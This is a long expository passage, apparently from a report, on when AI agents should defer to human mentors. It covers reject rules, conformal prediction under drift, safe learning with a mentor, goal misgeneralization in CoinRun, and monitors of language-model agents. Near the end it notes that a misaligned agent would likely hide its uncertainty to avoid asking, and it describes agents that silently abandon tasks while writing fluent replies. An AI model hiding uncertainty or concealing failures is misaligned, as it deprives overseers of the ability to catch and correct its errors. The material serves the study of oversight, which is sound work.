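The office can check a threshold against past letters. Coverage is the share of letters that the agent answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those letters. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 letters, a mentor marks every answer, and the office sorts the letters by how sure the agent was, surest first. The agent makes 1 error in the first 500 letters, 2 in the next 250, 6 in the next 150 and 31 in the last 100. The office can then work out what the coverage and selective risk would have been if the agent had answered only the letters it was surest of and asked about the rest.

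| Letters the agent answers | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Cost of errors and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 100 + 500 = 600 |
| 750 | 75% | 3 | 0.4% | 300 + 250 = 550 |
| 900 | 90% | 9 | 1.0% | 900 + 100 = 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 4,000 + 0 = 4,000 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. With a useful measure of confidence, the curve starts low and climbs towards the agent's overall error rate. A flat curve means the agent is as likely to be wrong when it is sure as when it is unsure, so asking only when unsure is no better than asking at random. An office with a limit on errors can find that limit on the curve and read off the coverage, while an office with a limit on the mentor's time can start from the coverage and read off the risk.

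The row with the lowest total loss is 75% coverage, where the selective risk is 0.4%. Chow's 1% threshold applies to the probability of error on the next letter, not to the average over the letters already answered. The 150 letters between 75% and 90% coverage have an error rate of 4%, so the agent should ask about all of them. Applying the threshold to the selective risk instead would lead to 90% coverage, where the total loss is the same as if the agent sent every letter to the mentor.

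Asking also has diminishing returns. The first 100 questions prevent 31 errors, the next 150 prevent 6, and the next 250 prevent 2. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) presents Chow's general result that, on a curve of errors against refusals, the slope at any point equals the threshold that produces it. The office should stop asking once one more question would prevent less than a hundredth of an error.

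All of this describes one sample of letters. If next year's post contains more letters like the last 100, the risk at full coverage rises even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Rare cases and false alarms

When unfamiliar letters are rare, as they may be at least at the start, even a sensitive detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 letter in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar letters with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In a million letters, it flags 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 199,800 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Less than 0.5% of the letters flagged for the mentor are unfamiliar.

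Under Chow's rule, the agent shouldn't ask about these letters. Even if it gets every unfamiliar letter wrong and every familiar one right, asking about all 200,750 flagged letters costs 200,750 units and prevents errors that would cost 95,000. Asking would be worthwhile only if the detector's false-alarm rate fell below about 9.4% while it still caught 95% of the unfamiliar letters.

The answer changes as unfamiliar letters become more common. If 1 letter in 100 is unfamiliar, the same detector flags 9,500 unfamiliar letters and 198,000 familiar ones. A flagged letter now has a 4.6% chance of being unfamiliar, so asking is worthwhile. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of unfamiliar letters, which the office cannot learn from the training data, as Fang and colleagues' first theorem showed. As that share grows, the office should ask more readily, at least until the mentors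 run out of time to answer.

These sums assume that the agent gets every unfamiliar letter wrong, but it may get some right. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, tested two simulated robots closing a box. When he changed the size and shape of the box, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these successes. Agia's own detector measures whether the robots' successive plans agree. Depending on the version, it raised alarms in 3% to 15% of the successes and caught 93% to 99% of the failures.

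That detector comes closer to what Chow's rule requires, since it responds to signs of error. But it caught only 44% of the failures in which the robots consistently did the wrong thing, so Agia added a second detector, a model that monitors video of the task, to find more of them. An agent that answered treaty claims wrongly but with steady confidence would fail in the same way.

### Learning when the mentor does better

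The chance that the mentor is wrong also varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Chow's rule with a fixed asking cost would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's guess.

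Madras and colleagues' remedy, learning to defer, trains the model to minimise the errors of the model and the doctor together. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed on. They prove that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which the doctor does equally well on every patient.

For a system that counts only errors, Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule. The model should defer on input x when

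max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where Y is the right answer and M is the mentor's. The left side is the model's chance of being right and the right side is the mentor's. To train a network to follow this rule, they add "defer" to its list of possible answers and use the loss

−ln p(right answer) − [1 if the mentor was right, otherwise 0] × ln p(defer).

Training always raises the probability of the right answer, and it raises the probability of deferring only on examples that the mentor got right.

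They tested a version of this on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a simulated annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. The network answered 52% of the images with 99.2% accuracy and deferred on the rest, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. This implies that the annotator was about 93% accurate on the deferred images, which is below the annotator's average because the network kept the easier images. A rival method that estimated the network's and the annotator's reliability separately answered 79% of the images, but its combined accuracy of 95.1% was no better than the annotator's alone. Which method is better depends on how much the annotator's time costs.

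Deferral can also make a system worse on some measures than either the classifier or the expert alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often innocent tweets in African-American English and other innocent tweets were labelled hateful or offensive. The two rates differed by 22.6 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated expert, but by 44.9 when a rival deferral method combined classifier and expert.

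The training relies on past data. Each example needs an input, the right answer and the mentor's answer, and Mozannar and Sontag assume that all the examples come from one unchanging distribution. Madras and colleagues treat the mentor as a fixed unknown. After the first mentors retire, a fixed model will go on deferring according to their strengths. Madras and colleagues suggest training on many people's decisions, since people tend to share habits of judgement, but that claim is about people living now. The training also doesn't help with new kinds of letter. The treaty claim has the same features as the average claim, so if the network learned to answer average claims itself, it will answer the treaty claim too instead of deferring.

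The office could instead keep the deferral rule in a small separate program and refit it whenever the mentors change. This does not change the agent's weights, but each refit needs a new batch of letters with both the right answers and the new mentors' answers.

### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs error probabilities that a network may get wrong. Conformal prediction is a way to turn any measure of confidence, even a poor one, into a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the commonest version in four steps. Here are the steps for the office's classifier, with its two categories of pension claims and changes of address:

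1. Take the model's own measure of confidence, here the probability it gives to each answer.
2. Define a score that is high when an answer fits the letter badly, such as 1 minus that probability.
3. Collect calibration letters that the model did not train on, and score the right answer to each. Suppose nine letters score 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.38, 0.65 and 0.80. Choose a tolerated error rate α, here 20%. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. That is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.65.
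4. For a new letter, keep every answer that scores no more than 0.65, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.35.

For the ordinary claim, the two answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so the agent keeps one and acts on it. For the muddled letter, each answer has a probability of 0.50, so the agent keeps both and asks.

If the new letter is the same sort of letter as the nine others, the kept answers will include the right one at least 80% of the time. When all ten scores are put in order of size, the new letter's score is equally likely to be in any position, and in eight of the ten it's no higher than the cut-off. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model keeps more answers and asks more often.

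The guarantee covers all letters together, so the error rate can be higher among those the agent answers alone. If the agent keeps a single answer for half the letters, up to 40% of those answers could be wrong without breaking the 20% limit. The guarantee is also an average over kinds of letter, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that every error could fall in one group. If 1 letter in 1,000 concerns a new treaty, the agent could get all of them wrong and still meet a 99% target. The office can calibrate each group separately, but only for groups it already knows about. A 99% target also needs at least 99 calibration letters, because with fewer the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list.

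The same method can set a detector's threshold using familiar letters alone. For the ten familiar letters scored in the first section and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 20%, the threshold is the ninth-lowest score, because 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. That score was 41. A new familiar letter then has at most a 20% chance of raising a false alarm. The method doesn't limit misses, and the unfamiliar letters that scored 19, 33 and 39 all pass. Agia set his plan-consistency threshold this way from successful runs, and he notes that a guarantee of catching failures would also need a record of failures, which no office has for failures that haven't happened yet.

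### Why drift voids the guarantee

The proof assumes that the new letter could just as well have been one of the calibration letters, a property called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that for two coin tosses, this requires only that heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, and so are letters drawn one by one from a well-shuffled sack, even though each draw affects what remains.

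Drift breaks this condition because the order of the letters then matters. If the model gives the right answers slightly less probability each year, a new letter's score is more likely than the calibration scores to rank ninth or tenth. In the extreme case it always ranks tenth, and the agent discards the right answer every time while the office still expects it to keep the right answer 80% of the time.

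Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested standard conformal prediction on two and a half years of records of electricity sent between two Australian states. Its ranges were meant to contain the true quantity 90% of the time, but they did so 85.2% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the same records into random order, the figure rose to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the ordering. Most of it occurred during a long stretch in the middle, when the quantities were noisier. The researchers also refitted the forecasting model at every step, which an agent with fixed weights cannot do.

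They also prove a limit on how far the guarantee can fall. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the distributions that produced calibration letter i and the new letter. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the letters are independent, the guarantee falls by at most about twice the average d_i. An average distance of 0.01 therefore lowers it by at most 2 percentage points, while an average of 0.5 leaves no guarantee.

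Several repairs exist, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption:

- Give recent letters more weight. Barber and colleagues reduced the weight of each calibration point by 1% for every step back in time, which brought the electricity result to 89.0%. This assumes slow drift and a continuing supply of recent letters with known right answers.
- Reweight the old letters to match the new mix. If letters from abroad rise from 5% to 20% of the post, each stored letter from abroad counts four times as much. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this works only if the office knows the new mix and the right answer to each letter is unchanged. It can handle an input shift but not a new pension age, and it cannot add weight to a kind of letter that the stored sample lacks.
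- Adjust α as results arrive. Gibbs and Candès's method, which Barber and colleagues describe, lowers α when the sets have recently missed too often, so that the agent keeps more answers. Somebody must learn the right answer afterwards, including for letters on which the agent never asked.
- Assume a limit on the total change and make the sets large enough for the worst case within it. Cauchois and colleagues take this route, which is only as good as the assumed limit.

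For gradual drift, the first repair can work well. If the distance to the newest letter grows by at most ε with each step back, Barber and colleagues show that their weighting weakens the guarantee by at most 200ε. Suppose the post drifts by 0.1 a year. If the office gets 10,000 letters a year and learns the right answer to every one, ε is 0.00001 and the loss is at most 0.2 percentage points. If mentors check only 100 letters a year, ε is 0.001 and the loss could reach 20 points. So the guarantee depends less on how fast the post drifts than on how many letters the office checks between changes. Barber and colleagues add that when new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

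The office can recalibrate by changing only the cut-off, not the agent's weights. This doesn't make an old model any better informed, so the agent keeps its error rate at the target by asking more and more often. If the cut-off has risen from 0.65 to 0.90 after fifty years, for example, the agent keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.10. For a letter whose two possible answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the agent used to keep one answer, but now it keeps both and sends the letter to the mentor.

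### What to do while waiting for an answer

Chow's rule assigns a single penalty to asking, but asking also means waiting for an answer. Madras and colleagues point out that after a case is passed on, somebody often still has to decide it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a penalty for refusing, c(x), that depends on the input, so the threshold also varies from case to case.

The harm caused by asking depends on the fallback, meaning what the agent does until the mentor replies. Suppose a widow with no other income files a claim that the agent has a 20% chance of getting wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

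| Choice | Expected cost | The agent should prefer this to answering when its chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | – |
| Ask, and pay nothing until the mentor replies | 1 + 30 for hardship = 31 | 31% |
| Ask, and pay a provisional sum | 1 + 5 for likely overpayment = 6 | 6% |

If the only fallback is to withhold payment, the agent does better to guess. With a less harmful fallback, the same model should ask, even though it is just as uncertain. An office that wants a cautious agent may therefore gain more from designing a better fallback than from improving its detector.

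Stopping is a common default, but whether it is safe depends on the task. Agia's monitor halts the robot when either detector raises an alarm. Agia wants fast detection of erratic movement, which can knock things over, and accepts a slower response when the robot is only failing to make progress. Stopping does little harm when a robot arm is above a table, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a danger. An agent that stops partway through a long task may also leave things worse than if it had never started.

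A good fallback does little harm whichever answer is right, and it stays tolerable if the mentor takes a year to reply. A provisional payment meets both conditions if the office can recover the money later. The fallback should also depend as little as possible on the judgement in doubt. If the agent has to decide which flagged letters come from people in hardship, it relies on the same fixed model that failed to interpret them. Paying the same provisional sum on every flagged claim wastes some money but avoids this dependence.

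Fallbacks go out of date too. Continuing last year's payment is harmless for a month, but at 3% inflation a frozen payment loses half its value in about 23 years. An instruction to refer the case to the head of claims fails when the office abolishes the post. Because a fallback that nobody has used for decades may fail the first time the agent uses it, the office has to review its fallbacks as often as its thresholds.

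## Agents that ask for help while they act

The threshold rules treat each letter as a separate decision, with a known penalty for getting it wrong. But an agent that handles a whole pension case, from the first claim to the last payment, makes decisions that affect which letters it sees next and what it can still do about them.

### What changes when one choice leads to the next

Suppose the agent wrongly records a living pensioner as dead. Her payments stop, and her later letters go into a closed file that nobody reads. Handling other cases well cannot make up for this error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call such irreparable errors catastrophes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They point out that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error.

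The longer an agent is meant to serve, the more careful it has to be with each decision, because small risks of catastrophe add up. If each letter carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and the office gets 10,000 letters a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or 63%. After fifty years it is more than 99%. To keep the total risk over a century to 1%, the risk per letter would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

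Trial and error also becomes dangerous. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then switch. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption, such as prior knowledge, recoverable errors or somebody to ask.

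A case can also be new even though every letter in it is ordinary. A pensioner reports a change of address, then a new bank account, then asks for all arrears at once. The office sees each of these requests every day, but all three in one week may mean that a thief has taken over the pension. A detector that scores letters one at a time would flag nothing. One that scores whole sequences would flag too many cases. With 20 kinds of letter there are 8,000 possible sequences of three and 3.2 million of five, so most longer cases don't exactly match any earlier one, even when nothing is wrong.

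### A guarantee for an agent with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn safely under these conditions if it has a mentor. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. The agent starts with no knowledge and cannot start over after a mistake. There may be infinitely many states, so it may never see the same one twice. At any step it can ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take there. The agent learns only from these answers, not from rewards.

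Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret grows by 1 at every step. Some earlier work compares the two only on the states the agent reaches. By that standard an agent in Hell does perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues say the reward guarantees in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 work on agents with mentors use this kind of comparison. Their definition doesn't require the mentor to be the best possible guide, because the agent only has to do nearly as well.

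The agent also needs to transfer what it learns between similar states. The assumption, called local generalization, is

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. If the agent reuses in state s an answer it got in state s′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a description of the spots that places them far apart. The pension office would likewise have to record "past pension age" as a feature, because ages just below and just above 65 are otherwise close together.

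The agent then works as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks up the states in which the mentor chose that same action and finds the nearest one.
3. If it is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. From time to time it also asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps getting answers.

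### How the proof works

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. An example with invented figures shows what each reduction adds. The agent makes T = 1,000,000 decisions between two actions, a single feature ranging from 0 to 1 describes each state, and L = 0.1.

1. The starting point is a learner that sees the mentor's answer after every guess and makes at most ten mistakes in total. Plaut and colleagues show it only a random sample of k answers, which multiplies the limit on expected mistakes by T/k. Their formula sets k at T^(3/4), about 32,000 here, so the limit becomes about 320.
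2. The distance check makes each mistake cheap. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a state within ε, so a mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe. The formula sets ε at 0.001, so 320 mistakes add about 3% in total. The check itself needs few questions, because only about 1,000 points that are 0.001 apart fit between 0 and 1 for each action.
3. The last reduction turns safety into reward. The agent can fall behind the mentor by ending up in worse states or by taking worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues show that the total loss is at most about T times the extra risk of catastrophe, which is 32,000 here out of a possible 1,000,000.

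If T rises to 100 million, the share of letters that the agent asks about falls from 3.2% to 1%, and the extra risk falls from 3% to 1%. In general, with n features, regret and questions are both at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. The agent gets ever closer to the mentor's performance while asking ever more rarely. The paper describes this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can do so in an unknown and unbounded environment where errors are permanent.

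With more features, the rate of questions falls very slowly as the agent makes more decisions. By the formula, an agent making a million decisions would ask for help on 3.2% of them with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. To halve the rate with ten features, it would need to make about 4 million times as many decisions. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that an initial set of examples would help a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. A pension agent would have such a set from its training.

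An agent with frozen weights could measure distances to the answers in its notes, but the learning algorithm would have to be a separate program that keeps changing.

### What a changing world does to the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed from the start. If the pension age rises, a 66-year-old's claim is still at distance zero from one the mentor has already answered, so the agent gives the old answer and never asks. The office could let stored answers expire after a year, but then the agent would have to ask again for every answer it still needs, and the total number of questions would grow in proportion to time.

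The limit on questions also depends on the spread of the states raised to the power n, and input shift increases that spread. Suppose the letters move by 1 unit a year along one feature and the agent asks whenever a letter is more than 0.1 from a stored answer. With no other features, it needs about ten questions a year for each possible action. If the letters also vary by 10 units along a second feature, it needs about 1,000 questions to cover the new strip they enter each year. A third feature of the same width raises the number to 100,000. That is ten times as many letters as the office receives in a year, so the agent would ask about nearly all of them. This worst case assumes that letters fill the whole space. Real letters may occupy a small part of it, and the office could measure how much.

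The proof also assumes limits on how the states arrive. In one version, the states at each step cannot be much more concentrated than a fixed baseline distribution allows, so a kind of letter that the baseline excludes can never appear. A world that keeps producing new kinds of letter breaks this condition. The other version allows any sequence of states, but the mentor's policy must be simple enough that even an opponent choosing the letters could force only a limited number of mistakes. A cut-off age in whole years up to 120 qualifies, because each mistake rules out about half of the remaining cut-offs and six mistakes are enough to find the right one. A cut-off that can fall anywhere on a continuous scale does not qualify, because the opponent can keep choosing letters closer to it.

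Finally, the agent has to compute distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The widow's treaty claim would be measured at a distance of zero from a familiar case, so the agent would not ask for help.

### How much an agent must ask when answers keep changing

If the right answers keep drifting, no algorithm can guarantee a low error rate while its questions die out. Suppose a cut-off can move up or down with each new letter, changing the right answer for at most a share Δ of letters each time. After m letters without a question, the cut-off may have moved up far enough to change the right answer for a share mΔ of letters, or down by as much. The right answers in these two cases differ for a share 2mΔ of letters, so whatever the agent answers, it is wrong on at least a share mΔ of all letters in one of them.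 To guarantee an error rate below e, it must therefore ask at least once every e/Δ letters. If 10% of the answers can change in a year of 10,000 letters, Δ is 0.00001, and the agent must ask at least ten questions every year to guarantee an error rate below 1%.

Ten is a small number, but unfamiliarity can't trigger these questions, so the agent has to ask about cases it seems to understand.

Even an agent that was told the right answer after every guess would keep making some errors if the rule behind those answers kept changing. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) review the limits for such a learner when the rule drifts by up to Δ per step and the mix of inputs stays the same. They credit Long with the best general result, that some algorithm can hold its error rate to ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/d, where d measures how complicated the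 possible rules are. Halving the tolerated error therefore cuts the drift this result allows to a quarter.

Helmbold and Long proved a lower limit on the error rate, which Hanneke and colleagues also report. They consider n equal groups of inputs, each with its own cut-off, as when ten occupations each have their own pension age. If Δ is at least e⁴ε²/n, where e⁴ is about 55, then for every algorithm and every moment there is a drifting rule that makes the chance of error at that moment greater than ε. With ten occupations and the drift above, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below about 0.14%, even if the mentor answers every letter. If the mentor answers only every hundredth letter, the rule can drift a hundred times as far between answers and the limit rises tenfold, to about 1.4%. An agent that asked about letters near the cut-offs could do better than 1.4%. Hanneke and colleagues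 also study learners that choose when to ask, and show how many questions are sufficient.

Under steady drift, an agent cannot be sure of matching its mentor in the long run, and it will always need the mentor's help. The office should plan for permanent rates of questions and errors, and can reduce one by accepting more of the other.

### When there is no mentor

An agent may still be acting after its mentors are gone. Plaut describes a 2026 result by Liaw and himself for an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining means following a known safe fallback that always earns 0. Acting may earn more or lose a great deal, and an agent that abstains does not learn what acting would have earned. The result assumes that acting earns a positive reward on fully familiar inputs, and that the reward for acting falls no faster than a known rate as inputs become less familiar.

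Suppose acting earns at least 1 on a fully familiar letter and the reward falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. At a distance of 2 the agent can't lose anything by acting, and at a distance of 6 it can lose at most 2 per attempt. The agent divides the possible inputs into small regions. It acts in each region near the familiar centre until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm, and it always abstains in regions too far out. When it has more decisions ahead, it can gain more from what it learns, so it can explore further out.

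This design suits a fixed model because the underlying policy never changes. The agent only learns where to use that policy, and it can store its record of good and bad regions outside the weights. But the proof assumes that all inputs come independently from one unchanging distribution. If the world changes, a region that the agent marked as safe may be dangerous decades later, and the agent will keep acting there.

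### A game in which asking at random worked as well

CoinRun is a video game in which a character jumps over gaps, avoids monsters and collects a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right. An agent trained on them learns to run to the right-hand wall, and when the coin is somewhere else, it jumps over the coin and keeps running. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the training levels placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the trained agent could find coins anywhere in the level. This fix works only if someone realises before training that the coin's position will matter.

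Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could ask for help instead. They trained one agent on the standard levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin at random positions. On 1,000 of the new levels, the first agent could ask the mentor to supply the next move at any step. A run earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

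Five of the triggers were based on the agent's uncertainty. Depending on the trigger, the agent asked for help when the highest probability or logit among its possible moves was low, when the probability or logit of its chosen move was low, or when the probabilities were evenly spread. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold from the training levels, for example at the uncertainty that the agent exceeded on 20% of training steps. All five triggers did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. However, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and it rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle.

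A threshold that flagged 20% of training steps also flagged almost exactly 20% of steps in the new levels. The agent was therefore about as unsure in the new levels as in the old ones, and monitoring its overall rate of questions would not have revealed the change.

Two other triggers used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to place normal examples close to one point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One scored the raw screen image and barely beat the triggers based on doubt. The other scored the agent's internal features and did better. Yet a rule that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the Deep-SVDD triggers and significantly better than the five based on doubt. The random requests often came early in a level, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

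To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the new levels, which nobody could do before a real deployment. Both did far better than every other method. The trigger that used the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that used the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the mentor's jumps happened to lead to coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin.

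That gap is permanent for a model with frozen weights, just as the pension agent will always lack a feature for treaties. A separate detector that reads the raw letters could detect a treaty, and the office can replace it without changing the agent's weights. But the raw-picture version of Deep-SVDD shows that reading raw input isn't enough without examples of the change, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels.

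Plaut reports a newer study by Czempin, Trinh and others, under submission in 2026, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The two rules that did best were simple. One asked when the agent's most likely move had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at each step, without looking at the game. An ensemble and Deep-SVDD did not beat a baseline that decided at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The two studies got different results for triggers based on doubt, perhaps because they used different rules for handing over control.

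The rule that ignored the game worked for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. The longer a level lasted, the more likely the agent was to have asked for help, and long levels were often ones in which it had missed the coin. Reaching the wrong goal did no harm in CoinRun, so asking late still helped. Plaut notes that the worrying case is a harmful wrong goal, and he suggests a version of the game in which reaching it kills the character.

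All these triggers also depend on the agent's cooperation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He proposes training agents to be uncertain about their own objective, so that asking helps them pursue it. If a fixed model lacks that uncertainty after training, its owners cannot add it later, but they can still monitor the agent from outside.

### Judging a whole run

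A monitor can assess a whole run of actions instead of single inputs. Agia's detector, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, does this by adding up its scores. His robots plan several moves ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. A robot may have two good ways around an obstacle, and one plan that goes left followed by one that goes right need not signal trouble. At each step the detector therefore samples many plans and measures the distance D between the old and new distributions of moves. The score so far is the sum

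η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

and the monitor raises an alarm when η passes a threshold. The sum catches a robot that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout a task, which no single step would reveal.

Each distance is zero or more, so their running total never falls and is highest at the end of a run. A conformal threshold set from the final totals of past successful runs therefore limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new run. A threshold applied separately to each step limits the chance only at that step. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, a successful run of 100 steps would avoid an alarm only 0.6% of the time.

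Like any conformal threshold set only on successes, this one doesn't guarantee that failures will be caught, and drift weakens its limit on false alarms. If pension cases gradually come to need more steps, their totals will rise and more ordinary cases will raise alarms. An agent that runs continuously also has no natural end to a run, so the office would have to divide the agent's work into cases and restart the sum for each one.

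Agia tested the method on a real robot pushing a chair, using ten successful runs to set the threshold and ten successes and ten failures to test it. The plan detector caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. His second detector, the model that watches video, caught nine with no false alarms. Together they caught all ten with one false alarm. Setting the threshold with ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, and Agia notes that combining detectors may raise the rate. He also notes that the detectors recognise failures only as they occur, which may be too late if the failure is irreversible.

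Similar monitors exist for language-model agents that use software tools. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study silent failures, in which an agent stops before the job is done, reports no error and writes a fluent reply. They tested agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. At each step the monitor records the model's internal features h and computes

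z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations from successful runs and d is the number of features. A run's score is its highest z, so the method needs no examples of failure.

On 660 runs, this score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps gave 0.716, and the two margins of error overlap. Measuring how far the text was from that of successful runs gave only 0.551. A language model acting as judge labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict separated failures from successes no better than chance. On a smaller set that excluded runs with tool-reported errors, the AUROC of the internal score fell to 0.624.

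When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif report that, with a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms are real when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are real when 1% fail. These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first, and keeping every alarm in the audit record so that nobody can quietly delete the failures.

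They also replayed runs and checked after each action whether the goal was still within reach, to find the step at which each failure became unavoidable. In one set of 596 failures, only 66 had such a step. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, so a reviewer who read the alarm soon enough could have finished the job. The share of failures with such a step varies widely with the agent and the task. It was 87% for a different model on telephone-company tasks, where a review at the end would have come too late for most failures.

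When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customers with another, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the monitor of internal features went from 0.781 to 0.810. The people who write to a pension office will change far more over a century than one simulated customer differs from another, so a monitor based on the wording of letters is likely to go out of date first. However, the internal monitor's reference data do not carry over well to a new kind of task or a different agent. A fixed model stays the same agent, but its tasks will change, and Naagarajan and Streif advise periodic rechecks. These can be small, since the calibration stayed stable with as few as five successful runs. But the office has to know which runs succeeded, and with a pension it may not find out for years.

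## Whether language models notice the unfamiliar and say so

The pension office would probably base its agent on a language model, a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such a model already computes surprisal, which can serve as its unfamiliarity score. It can also write "I do not know", but a model can have the first ability without the second.

### A signal without the words

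Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested whether a model trained only to predict text could notice the unfamiliar and say so. They trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used from antiquity until the early twentieth century. They first removed every Latin letter and Arabic numeral from the text. The model has 318 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

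Their measure of unfamiliarity was perplexity, which is surprisal on another scale:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 31 means the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones.

The team wrote three groups of 92 short prompts about Chinese history. The first group described real events, and the second described invented ones, such as an emperor sending an army against the Arab Empire. The third added an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for the mixed ones (4.24 times). Each real prompt appeared in full at most once in the training data, so the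 model had learned which people, places and deeds go together.

The widow's treaty claim resembles the third group, since it puts one unfamiliar element in a familiar letter. A language model might therefore detect what the classifier could not, but only if the office scores short passages rather than the whole letter. For example, if a 300-token letter has a perplexity of 30 except for a ten-token clause with a perplexity of 1,000, the perplexity of the whole letter is only about 34.

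The perplexity scores of invented and real events also overlapped considerably. If the scores were normally distributed, the averages and spreads that Chen and colleagues report would give an AUROC of roughly 0.77 for separating the two.

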